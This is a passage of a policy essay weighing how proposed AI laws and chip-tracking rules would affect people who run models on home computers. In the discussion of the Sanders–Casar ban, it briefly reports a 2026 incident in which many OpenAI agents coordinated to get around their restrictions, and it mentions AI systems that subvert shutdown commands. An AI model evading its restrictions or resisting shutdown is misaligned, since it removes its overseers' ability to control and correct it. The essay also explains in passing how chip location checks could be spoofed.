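If the best models run only in monitored data centres, whoever monitors the data centres may be able to read what people ask. This is the main complaint in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay probably by the blogger 1a3orn, whom Plan A lists among its constructive critics. To check that nobody is secretly training AI, the governments would tap the data centres' optical cables and could read the data as plain text. The essay compares this to letting a government into every file on your computer. Plan A predicts that nearly the whole economy will depend on AI, so the taps would expose nearly everything people do.

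AI 2040 provides for some privacy through zero data retention, meaning that the operator doesn't store a user's questions. According to the critic, at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could serve consumers on those terms, and only with comparatively weak AI. Up to 100 million could run with a "probabilistic" version, which presumably keeps some conversations and deletes the rest, and up to 100 billion could run with no such protection. At those ceilings, about one chip in a million would be fully private. The fully private allowance is about 6% of the computing capacity that OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025.

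Alexander cites zero data retention as a reason to welcome Plan A, since OpenAI can already read and discuss its users' chats. He doesn't mention the limits, which make the benefit much smaller than his essay implies.

The critic also doubts that governments would keep the promise. Each side could punish the other for secretly training AI, but would have no reason to punish it for reading its own citizens' conversations. The critic therefore calls the privacy rules "a completely detachable part of the plan". A commenter argued that for any plan that controls AI and spreads power, there is a similar plan that controls AI but leaves power with the governments in charge, and those governments would always prefer the second. A co-author of Plan A replied that a group of governments, some of them real democracies, is still much less bad than a single world dictator.

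Krier criticized the same weakness on different grounds. Commercial monopolies are bad, he wrote, but the worst horrors of the past came from states, and the system of taps and shutdowns is built to catch cheating on the deal and would not prevent abuse. The odds AI 2040 gives for the deal collapsing within ten years strengthen this objection, because both governments would still have the taps and the chip registers if it did.

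AI 2040 answered that the American government can already see into data centres, take over a company under the Defense Production Act, or block a model with export controls. The taps would let foreign governments and the public see as well, which would make secret abuse harder. This is a strong reply about how companies train AI but a weak one about private conversations, which nobody wants foreign governments or the public to see. Commenters noted that the government now has to give a good reason, or lie, to obtain chat records from a company, and that it can lose in court. A permanent tap would remove those obstacles.

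Some defenders said that Plan A would change little because most people already use models on large companies' servers. One defender expected countries and companies to compete on privacy, with European governments auditing each other because they would not want their neighbours reading their state secrets. The critic did not expect foreign customers to get such protection, and argued that open-weight models protect even people who never download one. A firm can run such a model on its own servers, and small providers can sell private access to it. As with strong encryption, if many ordinary people use open-weight models, using one does not make a person look suspicious.

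How acceptable these proposals are depends on how likely superintelligence is. The writer Ramez Naam said that they violate at least the spirit of the American constitution's protections for speech and against searches. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, replied that Naam was comparing Plan A with a world in which AI races ahead and nothing goes badly wrong. Vitalik Buterin said he would side with the critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology and lean towards Plan A if he expected superintelligence in 2030, but he did not know which was right. He preferred the halt mechanism to earlier ideas because, like his own "soft pause", it would stop everyone's chips together.

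Buterin suggested that both camps agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. Mowshowitz liked the idea but asked who would make such an agreement and keep it. The trigger for consumer hardware is the same kind of rule, so the same question applies. It is also a poor measure of danger, since the world could buy twice as many phones and laptops without anyone using them to train AI models.

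In reply to the blogger's essay, one of the authors conceded that Plan A "would still work OK" without the ban on open-weight models and with much more private use of AI. Another commenter objected that terrorists would then engineer pandemics. The reply was that this would probably happen eventually, but better defences against disease might prevent the worst. Those two changes would meet most of the objections about using AI, since people could again run new models on their own machines, but they would not change the rules on owning AI chips. The home-server owner would still have to register a second-hand H100, and everyone else would still depend on the production trigger and on how manufacturers chose to design chips that can't train AI.

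## US draft laws requiring permits or bans, and who they would cover

Plan A and MIRI's treaty depend on China's agreement, but campaigners and politicians have also drafted laws that the United States could pass alone. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small advocacy group in Washington, wrote one bill in 2024 and a much narrower one in 2025. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed two more in 2026, one of them with a member of the House of Representatives. The four bills set their limits using different measures, including operations, megawatts, dollars and human ability, and the choice of measure largely determines whether a bill could affect someone with one computer at home.

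### The 2024 bill: permits for AI and a form for each chip

CAIP first posted its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* in March 2024 to turn part of a safety plan by the company Gladstone AI into law. The bill would create a federal agency to sort AI systems into levels of concern. Zvi Mowshowitz's section-by-section review, *RTFB*, describes four levels.

| Level of concern | Test | Duties |
|---|---|---|
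| Low | Fewer than 10<sup>24</sup> operations in the final training run | None |
| Medium | 10<sup>24</sup> operations or more | Register the training plan and test the system every month |
| High | An ability that could pose a major security risk, or closeness to the best AI of the day | Separate permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment |
| Extremely high | For the agency to define within 12 months | Further requirements, which Mowshowitz thought no such system could meet |

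One RTX 5090 running at full speed would need more than 70 years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so people who train models on a single card would stay in the first row. But the agency could change that number, because the bill sets it only "initially".

People who run models at home could feel the effects sooner. A model with 30 billion parameters, about the most that fits on an RTX 5090, reaches 10<sup>24</sup> operations after roughly 5.6 trillion tokens of training. Its developer would have to register it, test it monthly, and stop training if it scored 80% on any of several listed benchmarks, which would make it high-concern. Models of this size soon catch up with larger ones, so they would not stay below a fixed score for long.

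After that, the model would need permits, including one to possess its weights. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit would be a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year in jail. Read literally, this could apply to someone who downloads a high-concern model and runs it on a graphics card. The bill exempts models that already existed, so old downloads would probably be safe.

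The hardware permit looks like a rule for data centres. Each permit would cover one particular collection of machines, and an owner who substantially enlarged or changed the collection would have to apply again. The agency would judge how applicants defend against hackers, prevent theft and check the identities of their customers, which someone with a gaming computer does not have.

The bill's hardware monitoring rules go further and would create a registry of all high-performance AI hardware, according to Neil Chilson, who works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute. In Reason's 2024 article *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, he wrote that it would be a crime to "buy, sell, gift, receive, trade, or transport" even one covered chip without the required form. (Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk.) Both buyer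 and seller would be responsible, and "transport" could apply to someone who moves house with an H100 in the car.

Someone buying a single H100 would therefore almost certainly have to deal with the form. Whether an RTX 5090 would require the form depends on what counts as high-performance, which Mowshowitz, who otherwise liked this part of the bill, wanted clarified. If an agency used the performance limit in the export rules, the card would be included, since those rules already keep it out of China.

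Chilson opposes the bill. Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, called Chilson's account of it deeply misleading in his *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*. He disputed what Chilson had written about weather-forecasting models, open-source projects and the length of emergencies, but not the claim about single chips.

### Penalties and emergency powers

The heaviest penalties, 10 to 25 years in prison, would be for people who knowingly defy the agency, for example by training a system after being refused a permit, lying on an application or ignoring an emergency order. Mowshowitz thought few people would need to fear these penalties, but noticed an odd incentive not to apply, because going ahead after a refusal would be a felony, while going ahead without ever applying would be only a misdemeanour.

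In an emergency, the agency could issue an order forbidding named people to use or physically approach "specified frontier AI systems or hardware". It could also seize or encrypt model weights and suspend all use of frontier AI. The clause granting these powers appears in *Biden’s AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024), a hostile opinion piece in The Federalist. It is unclear whether "frontier" describes the hardware as well as the systems. If it does not, an order could name an ordinary computer.

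The President could declare an emergency for up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. Chilson wrote that the head of the agency could also shut down the frontier AI industry for six months without the President's approval. Green-Lowe replied that such an order would lapse after two months unless the President approved it. Under either reading, the agency head could stop people from using the systems for weeks without any elected politician's approval.

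Mowshowitz dislikes states of emergency but defended these powers. He argued that a President would have to be able to stop an AI project that became an imminent threat, and that waiting for Congress to pass a law would be absurd. He thought the government could already do this in practice, and preferred to have the power written down. He invited critics to suggest a better way. His argument works well for a company's data centre, but gives little reason to cover people running models at home, since no government could switch off thousands of scattered copies in a few days.

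### Rules that tighten more easily than they loosen

The agency could also add to the list of covered chips or lower the thresholds. Chilson called the rulemaking powers a "one-way ratchet" because they make it easy to tighten rules and hard to relax them. A court could overturn a stricter definition related to frontier AI only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so would not pose a major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. The agency would have to review its thresholds for high-concern AI by 1 September each year, but only to see whether they were strict enough. Mowshowitz wanted it to look for unnecessary thresholds too.

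This is the most worrying part of the bill for owners of gaming cards. A fixed speed limit covers more cards over time unless somebody raises it. Sastry and colleagues had recommended yearly reviews. The bill's review would only catch a limit that had become too lax, so an outdated limit that had started to cover home computers would stay in place.

Congress could reject a rule, but the agency could easily bring it back. Normally an agency may not reissue a rule that is substantially the same as one Congress has rejected. Under the bill, changing one important threshold or consequence by 20% would make it a different rule. If Congress voted down a rule requiring forms for chips above 5,000 TPP, the agency could set the limit at 6,000, and the RTX 5090, at about 6,700, would still need a form. Mowshowitz agreed with Chilson on this point and wanted the provision deleted.

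A commenter on an online forum's copy of Mowshowitz's review, *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, thought Mowshowitz had been too kind to this section, which he had at first called standard boilerplate. The commenter counted at least 50 measures in the bill that were new to federal law and argued that trying so many untested ideas at once gives a law too many ways to fail. The commenter also wrote that enforcing the bill would almost certainly do more harm than good.

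### Prior restraint and open models

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint means stopping people from publishing something until an official approves it, and American courts rarely uphold such rules. If a model's parameters count as speech, requiring a permit to publish them looks like prior restraint. The objection is weaker against the registry, because requiring a form to buy a chip doesn't restrict publication.

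Mowshowitz did not answer Duffield on the constitutional question. He complained that libertarian critics attack every AI bill in the same terms, so he could not tell from their reaction which bills really are unconstitutional. He wanted someone who would give odds on that. To test his own view of the bill, he asked an acquaintance who works in politics on other causes to read it. The acquaintance found it professionally drafted and "a very good v1", and objected mainly that it would create a new agency instead of using an existing one.

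Mowshowitz's own doubts were mostly about the agency's discretion. It would score each application partly on the applicant's resources and reputation, and following the rules would not guarantee a permit. He wrote that this could be a prelude to refusing Elon Musk or locking out newcomers. Howard had predicted the year before that people would compete to control a licensing board, and Mowshowitz, who supported regulation, saw an opening for that in the draft's text. He also thought the threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> operations was too low. He still backed the basic design because he thought technical rules with no room for judgment would be easy to get around unless they were much stricter for everyone.

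Mowshowitz agreed with the bill's opponents that it would in effect ban open-weight models classed as high-concern. Before allowing a company to release such a system, the agency would ask how the developer can trace its use, shut it down and stop others from altering it. A developer who has published the weights can do none of these things. By Mowshowitz's count, an open-weight model fails five of the eight tests. Officials would have to weigh the benefits of openness fairly and could not refuse automatically, but he did not see how an honest official could approve one. He thought this was right, since the bill is meant to restrict what people can do with dangerous software.

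Chilson claimed that open-source projects would have to identify all their users and make sure each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe answered that such projects would pay no application fee and that regulators would have to treat them fairly. But the waiver wouldn't help a project that couldn't pass the tests. The effect on home users would probably resemble Plan A's, with old models still available and the strongest new ones missing.

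Some of the bill's supporters wanted it to cover more. Jules Robins, who read it at Mowshowitz's request, called it hugely positive but complained that it did not cover people who trained a frontier model without specialised chips, by pooling many ordinary computers as SETI@home did. Mowshowitz expected that kind of training to stay very inefficient for some time, and preferred to go ahead with the bill anyway. Pluralis's training run on gaming cards two years later was far too small to prove him wrong.

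### The 2025 bill and the end of CAIP

The Center for AI Policy (2025) took a different approach in its Responsible AI Act, which would exempt developers who spend less than $1 billion on training and developers of narrow AI with limited uses. Larger developers would need independent auditors to confirm that their safeguards were adequate before they could get a permit to deploy a system. The bill kept emergency powers but added compensation for innocent parties.

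Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could have reached the 2024 bill's second level in two years. The new bill's threshold is about $1 billion, two thousand times that sum. It would not cover most companies that publish open-weight models if training a strong one costs little more than $100 million, the minimum Scott Alexander gave in 2026.

The hardware provisions also changed. CAIP's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) listed monitoring and reporting of hardware among its main provisions. The 2025 announcement instead listed minimum standards for AI data centres, covering physical security, cybersecurity and customer checks. It also proposed a team of government experts to follow trends in AI. None of the announced provisions would require people who buy graphics cards to fill in a form, though people who rent chips in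 a data centre might have to show identification.

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) described the new bill as ambitious by the standards of Congress but close to the minimum needed to protect humanity. That spring, Green-Lowe appealed for money, warning that the organisation would have to close within 30 days, and it shut down for lack of funds. Its staff had held more than 400 meetings with congressional offices in two years, and the 2024 bill still had no sponsor when Chilson wrote about it.

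A reader of Mowshowitz's review thought the bill could be useful even without a sponsor, because Congress would have a serious text ready if a disaster changed the politics. Computer owners therefore have a reason to care about the details of a bill that nobody expected to pass, since Congress might then pass it without rewriting the definitions.

### A moratorium on data centres

Sanders's first bill would restrict AI hardware but leave almost everyone's own computer alone. He introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), on 25 March, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It would stop all construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on AI safety, workers' share of the profits, and the effects of data centres on electricity bills and the environment. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

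An AI data centre, under the bill, is a set of buildings and equipment that meets this condition:

(same site or connected sites) **and** (same owner or operator) **and** (AI models "at scale" **or** (more than 20 megawatts **and** (20 kilowatts or more to one rack **or** liquid cooling)))

An H100 needs about 1.25 kilowatts, so 20 megawatts is enough for 16,000 of them, a thousand times MIRI's limit. A house with a 200-amp supply, common in the United States, can draw at most 48 kilowatts. Many gaming computers use liquid cooling, one of the signs listed in the bill, but it matters only above 20 megawatts.

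The bill's coverage is unclear because it does not define "at scale", a phrase that applies at any size. A person who runs a model for private use is not operating it at scale in the ordinary sense, but a university with sixteen H100s might be, and so might a hobbyist whose home server answers questions for several hundred people. If covered, these owners could keep and use their machines but could not upgrade them. The moratorium itself carries no fines or prison terms, although the Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas and carry out inspections. The Secretary would also publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre, including its noise levels.

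The definition requires a common owner or operator, so it would leave out most decentralised training. For example, the outside machines that trained Pluralis-8B belonged to many people, so they would not have counted as one data centre, though MIRI's treaty would have covered them as a cluster.

Two other parts of the bill reach further than the moratorium. The first is an export ban with the widest definition of hardware in any of these bills. The definition includes semiconductors and every product that contains an integrated circuit, including computers, so it covers any laptop or phone. The ban would apply only to exports to countries without comparable laws, and only to equipment meant for AI data centres or for training or running AI models at scale. A shop could still send a laptop abroad for ordinary use, but selling a gaming card abroad might be illegal if the shop knew that the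 buyer meant to lend it to a large decentralised training run.

The first condition for ending the moratorium in S. 4214 is that Congress pass a law under which the federal government reviews and approves "artificial intelligence products" before release. The condition sets no minimum size for these products. S. 4214 would not impose the approval requirement itself, but a later law that followed this wording literally could require approval for a small model that a student publishes for free. That would be a stricter rule than any in CAIP's two bills.

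### A ban on systems close to human ability

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a law whose main test does not mention hardware. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary of the bill, says that no person or entity may develop or deploy superintelligent AI, which it defines as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of tasks. A system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity would also count.

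Development of advanced AI would pause until a new cabinet-level agency had set rules. The agency would oversee the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

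In November 2026 Reason claimed in a headline that the ban would criminalise today's AI. That claim is plausible under the sponsors' definition, which requires only that an AI match humans over a broad range of tasks and does not specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. MIRI's treaty, by contrast, reserves the word superintelligence for AI much smarter than people. A leading chatbot in 2026 can translate dozens of languages, write working programs and answer questions in most academic subjects, which almost no single person can do. It still makes mistakes that a child would not, so a court could decide either way on whether it meets the definition.

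The words about modification widen the ban further. Users regularly improve a model by training it a little more or by connecting it to search engines and other tools. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, and nobody can prevent it. A developer could therefore break the law by publishing a model that falls short of human ability, if somebody else could easily raise it to that level.

The ban could apply to a person running an open-weight model at home if the model counted as superintelligent and the person "deployed" or developed it. The models that fit on a gaming card are about a year behind the best, so if a leading model counted as superintelligent in one year, home users might be running its equal the next. Engineers use "deploy" to mean putting a model into service, usually for other people, but the word could also cover installing one on a home computer. Someone who trained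 the model further might be developing it. The summary contains no exemption for personal use and sets no minimum for computing power or money spent.

The sponsors seem to be aiming at AI companies rather than owners of personal computers. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sanders's office, they describe their targets as "AI oligarchs" and the big AI laboratories, and say they want to hold companies to earlier promises to stop if their technology became unsafe. They cite a breach that came to light in July 2026, in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents worked together to get around their restrictions and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. Casar says that cutting-edge AI is less regulated than the average food truck. The announcement also includes systems that subvert shutdown commands in the list of banned AI.

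This only partly answers the charge about today's AI. Sanders and Casar think companies have already lost control of some systems, so they would presumably accept a ban that affects a few existing ones. They have given no comparable reason for including home users. An explicit exemption for private use would keep them out of the ban, but it would also let people run any dangerous model that had leaked, which is what Barnett and others fear most. The alternative is to leave the wording broad and trust prosecutors not to use it against individuals.

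Neither of Sanders's bills had become law by early December 2026. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both houses in the November elections. Transformer judged afterwards that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need President Trump's signature. According to Reason, Casar's priority for the new Congress is a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Even that ban would need careful wording, because a hobbyist can already ask a coding agent to improve a small model on a home computer.

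### Drawing the line by hardware or by ability

The four bills would treat a person with one RTX 5090 very differently.

| Bill | What sets the limit | Owning the card | Running a new open-weight model on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIP, 2024 | Operations and test scores for models, "high-performance" for chips | A form for each transfer, if the card counts | A permit, if the model is high-concern |
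| CAIP, 2025 | $1 billion spent on training | No announced duty | No announced duty for the user |
| S. 4214 | 20 megawatts with dense racks or liquid cooling, or AI "at scale" | No duty | No duty for private use |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Human-level ability, or a system easily modified to reach it | No duty | Possibly a crime |

Owners can find out in advance whether a hardware limit affects them, because speed and power use are printed on the box. A model's abilities, as MIRI pointed out, become known only after training, and even then an ordinary user can't tell whether an easy modification would put it over the limit. Officials can find a 20-megawatt building from its electricity supply, but they can't see which model a person is running without looking inside the computer. A ban on models with certain abilities would therefore either go unenforced at home or require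 the surveillance that Shavit wanted to avoid.

The reason to regulate AI models by ability is that people fear what the models can do. A hardware limit burdens harmless projects that need many chips and misses dangerous models that run on few. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that thresholds based on training compute are imperfect, but among the best available ways to identify models that deserve further scrutiny. Under CAIP's 2024 bill, which took this approach, the number of training operations determined which developers had to test their models, and the test results determined who needed a permit. This protects people who train small models at home, but not people who download models trained in a data centre.

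Gaming cards approach a fixed hardware limit slowly, but they can run models that reach a fixed limit on ability much sooner, because small models are catching up with large ones. A limit that rises with the best AI of the day, like one half of CAIP's test for high concern, would never cover home users. But it would also stop covering a model able to help design a biological weapon once better models existed.

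As chips get cheaper, $1 billion buys a larger training run, so CAIP's limit moves further from home computers every year, while a limit set in operations moves closer to them. CAIP's limit also exempts anyone who makes a strong model cheaply. DeepSeek trained a small model on the answers of its own larger model. A company that did the same with a rival's model could copy abilities that cost much more to create while staying far below $1 billion.

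## Reporting, customer checks and location verification in US chip policy

Congress has not passed any of those four bills, but the US government has written some tracking rules since 2023. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to add location checks for exported AI chips.

### Reporting a cluster of 100,000 chips

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It is best known for making companies report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but it also required any company or individual that bought, built or owned a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power to the Commerce Department. Owners did not need permission, and they did not have to list their chips or name their customers.

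Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the duty applied to any cluster that met this condition:

(machines in one data centre) **and** (links above 100 gigabits per second) **and** (peak speed of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for training AI)

Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out that the order did not specify how many bits each number in those operations should have. This matters because a chip does far more operations a second on short numbers than on long ones.

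| Size of each number | Speed of one H100 (trillion operations a second) | H100s needed to reach 10<sup>20</sup> | Multiple of MIRI's 16-chip limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 34 | 2.9 million | 184,000 |
| 32 bits | 67 | 1.5 million | 93,000 |
| 16 bits | 990 | 101,000 | 6,300 |
| 8 bits | 1,980 | 50,500 | 3,200 |

Data Center Dynamics thought the threshold most likely referred to 16-bit speeds, because AI companies usually quote those. That would put it at about 101,000 H100s, which would cost about $3 billion and draw about 126 megawatts. Few companies, if any, had a cluster that large when Biden signed the order.

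Running at full speed, a cluster at the hardware threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second would reach the training-run threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. A company with 10,000 H100s would need about four months, and would have to report the run but not the cluster.

A data centre would have needed about 240,000 RTX 5090s to reach the threshold with gaming cards. Cards in people's homes could not have counted, however many joined a training run, because they are not in one data centre and home internet connections are far slower than 100 gigabits per second.

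Companies had to report models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, at a much lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations. One server with eight H100s could reach that threshold in about five months at full speed, so a small biotechnology firm might have had to report. A single RTX 5090 would have needed more than seven years.

The order came closest to affecting ordinary individuals through its plans for rented computers. It told Commerce to propose rules requiring foreign resellers of American cloud services to check the identity of every foreign customer, however small the purchase. The reseller would record the customer's name, address, phone number, source of payment and the internet addresses used to log in. A student in Brazil who rented one GPU for an evening from a local reseller would have had to provide all this, unless Commerce exempted the reseller or that type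 of account.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the requirement to report clusters. Commerce could have lowered the reporting threshold without asking Congress, so critics who feared it would do so had a valid concern in principle. The threshold remained far above the capacity of a home computer for the fifteen months that the order lasted.

### Conditions on selling H200s to China

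A year later the Trump administration set much more detailed conditions, this time for chips going to China. Commerce had until then presumed it would refuse licences to sell advanced AI chips there. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs export controls, now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, qualifies.

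The exporter must describe how the Chinese data centre checks who its customers are. It must also list the intended cloud customers who will use the chips remotely from China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies have their headquarters there. Military users may not access the chips, even over the internet. The exporter must also describe the data centre's physical security, though the rule sets no minimum standard for it.

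An independent laboratory in the United States then tests a sample from each shipment. It measures the chips' speed, memory and connections to check that they are no more powerful than the exporter said. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal. For each product, the company may not sell China more than half the computing power it has sold to American customers.

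The Bureau of Industry and Security expected about 100 more licence applications a year, and estimates that its standard application takes 29.7 minutes to fill in. That estimate is very unlikely to include the time needed to collect a list of a Chinese cloud company's customers. Even so, the work is a small burden for a company the size of Nvidia.

One condition could leave people who run AI models at home with fewer models to choose from, though it would place no duty on them. If the Chinese buyer rents the chips out, neither it nor its customers may give the parameters of a model trained on the chips to anyone not named on the licence, unless the bureau agrees. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese start-up from publishing an open-weight model trained on rented H200s, since nobody can list everyone who will download it.

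An exporter that wanted to sell the RTX 5090 in China could apparently apply under the same conditions, because the card is well under both ceilings and the bureau's definition of memory bandwidth explicitly includes the graphics memory that gaming cards use. But the conditions are written for buyers that are data centres with guards and a screening procedure, and they make little sense for a shop that sells cards to gamers.

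Scott Alexander cites these conditions as evidence that people already accept customer checks on chips. The evidence is weak because the checks apply to companies that sell to a rival country, and most Americans will never notice them. People who don't protest these checks might still object to checks on their own purchases. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, presented the rule as a loosening, saying in a Bureau of Industry and Security summary that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology industry. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling the licensed H200s anyway, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

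### How the Chip Security Act would locate chips

Export licences cover the sale of chips, but a buyer in Malaysia or Singapore can still send them on to China. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to detect such transfers. As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in exported AI chips.

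Later versions are looser. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a text in June 2026 that gives Commerce a year. The department would have to require some "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that goes abroad or changes hands there, so that officials can tell whether it has gone illegally to China or another country under an American arms embargo. It could choose from several methods and vary them by region and buyer:

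- Inspectors could periodically count the chips at the buyer's approved site.
- An American company that keeps continuous control of the chips could certify that none are missing.
- A trusted server could locate each chip by sending it a message and timing the reply.

Ansari assessed location verification by timed reply, or ping. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away, which rules out mainland China. The chip is probably a good deal closer, since signals in optical cables travel at only about two-thirds of the speed of light, but officials don't need the exact distance. They learn which part of the world the chip is in, but not its street address.

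A slow or missing reply doesn't prove that a chip has been moved, because the chip may have a poor connection or be unplugged. The amendment therefore lets Commerce require a report when a check fails to confirm a chip's location, after a reasonable time for repairs. The method also depends on a secret key inside the chip. An owner who managed to copy the key could move the chip to Shenzhen and leave a small computer in Singapore to answer the pings.

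The other two methods are easier to cheat. The Washington Examiner's editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes defendants who allegedly put dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another. An inspector who counts boxes could miss this, but a ping would expose a dummy server because it can't respond. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice, as Shavit's were. Owners who know the date can move chips in and out. Rehman has no legal training, but the criticism is sound, since Commerce could satisfy the text with the weakest method on the list.

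Commerce could also keep a register of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current user. Anyone who designs, sells, ships or guards the chips would have to supply the information.

### What the Act leaves out

Huizenga's text excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centres, so it would leave out gaming cards, laptops and phones. It is narrower than the export rules it builds on, which restrict the RTX 5090 because of its speed. Commerce would also have to revise the definition routinely so that it covers only data-centre products. By contrast, the yearly review in CAIP's 2024 bill could only make the thresholds stricter.

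IAPS recommended using a chip's design and marketing to decide whether it needs a location check. The weakness of this approach is that the RTX 5090s that companies put into AI servers would need no check, although sending them to China would still break the export rules.

Under another clause, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to apply its requirements to chips in the United States, or to require kill switches, geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area) or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. These clauses mostly limit what Commerce must do and leave its other powers alone, so it could still try to demand a kill switch under existing export law. The exclusion of consumer chips is firmer because it is part of the definition of a covered product.

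The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). In July, lawmakers moved to add it to the annual defence bill with two other measures aimed at China (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One would stop sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class AI chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict sales of chip-making machines.

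Pressure grew in the autumn because a scandal around Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang raised national security concerns. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that the president might have no choice but to bargain. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the three measures the last approval they needed, Faisal reports. Negotiators had not yet released the package, and its wording may differ from Huizenga's. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law soon.

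### Smuggling, and Nvidia's objection

The bill's supporters rely mainly on criminal cases. A week before the committee vote, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. The indictment gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The day before the vote, the Justice Department announced another case against three people accused of plotting to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million, the Washington Examiner reports.

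A total of about $170 million for 600 chips implies about $283,000 each, roughly ten times the price of an H100 and close to the price of a server with eight of them. The 600 items were probably servers, which would contain about 4,800 chips. A few prosecutions show that smuggling happens, but not how much. Huang acknowledged to senators on 3 December that computers containing Nvidia chips were reaching China illegally.

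Nvidia has publicly objected to anything inside a chip that lets an outsider control it. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that Nvidia's GPUs have no kill switches or back doors and should not have any, because hackers would exploit them. He did not object to optional software that the owner controls. In *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law also objects to location checks, which it expects to weaken the systems that the chips power, including those in allied countries. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

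Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, says that Nvidia's own staff disagreed. In Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), he recalls them saying in technical talks, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nobody put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked about it. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. On 30 November 2026 it said that neoclouds (younger companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the software, and that it can track chips for American government audits.

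Huizenga's amendment would not require kill switches, which addresses that part of Nvidia's objection. It also would not require mechanisms that meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity, though it does not forbid them. The general worry about security is harder to dismiss, because any program that answers messages from outside gives attackers another target. Large data centres already run such programs to manage their machines, so the added risk there is probably small. It would be a bigger change for someone who deliberately keeps a computer offline.

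### What these rules ask of private owners

All these duties fall on sellers, exporters and operators of large clusters, and since 2025 the reason for them has been competition with China. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the Chip Security Act "is about winning the AI Arms Race". People who fear AI itself want something faster. Rehman objects that some of the Act's deadlines are longer than the time AI may take to become dangerous. If the Act passes in December 2026, Commerce could take until the end of 2030 to require the improved mechanisms identified in its first review. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence that year if governments do nothing.

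This motive protects American computer owners to some extent, because a government that wants to keep chips out of China has no use for the location of a gaming computer in Ohio. Under all of these rules, someone in the United States can buy, keep and use an RTX 5090, or a single H100, without telling the federal government. Only Biden's rule applied to owners as such, and its threshold was about $3 billion worth of chips.

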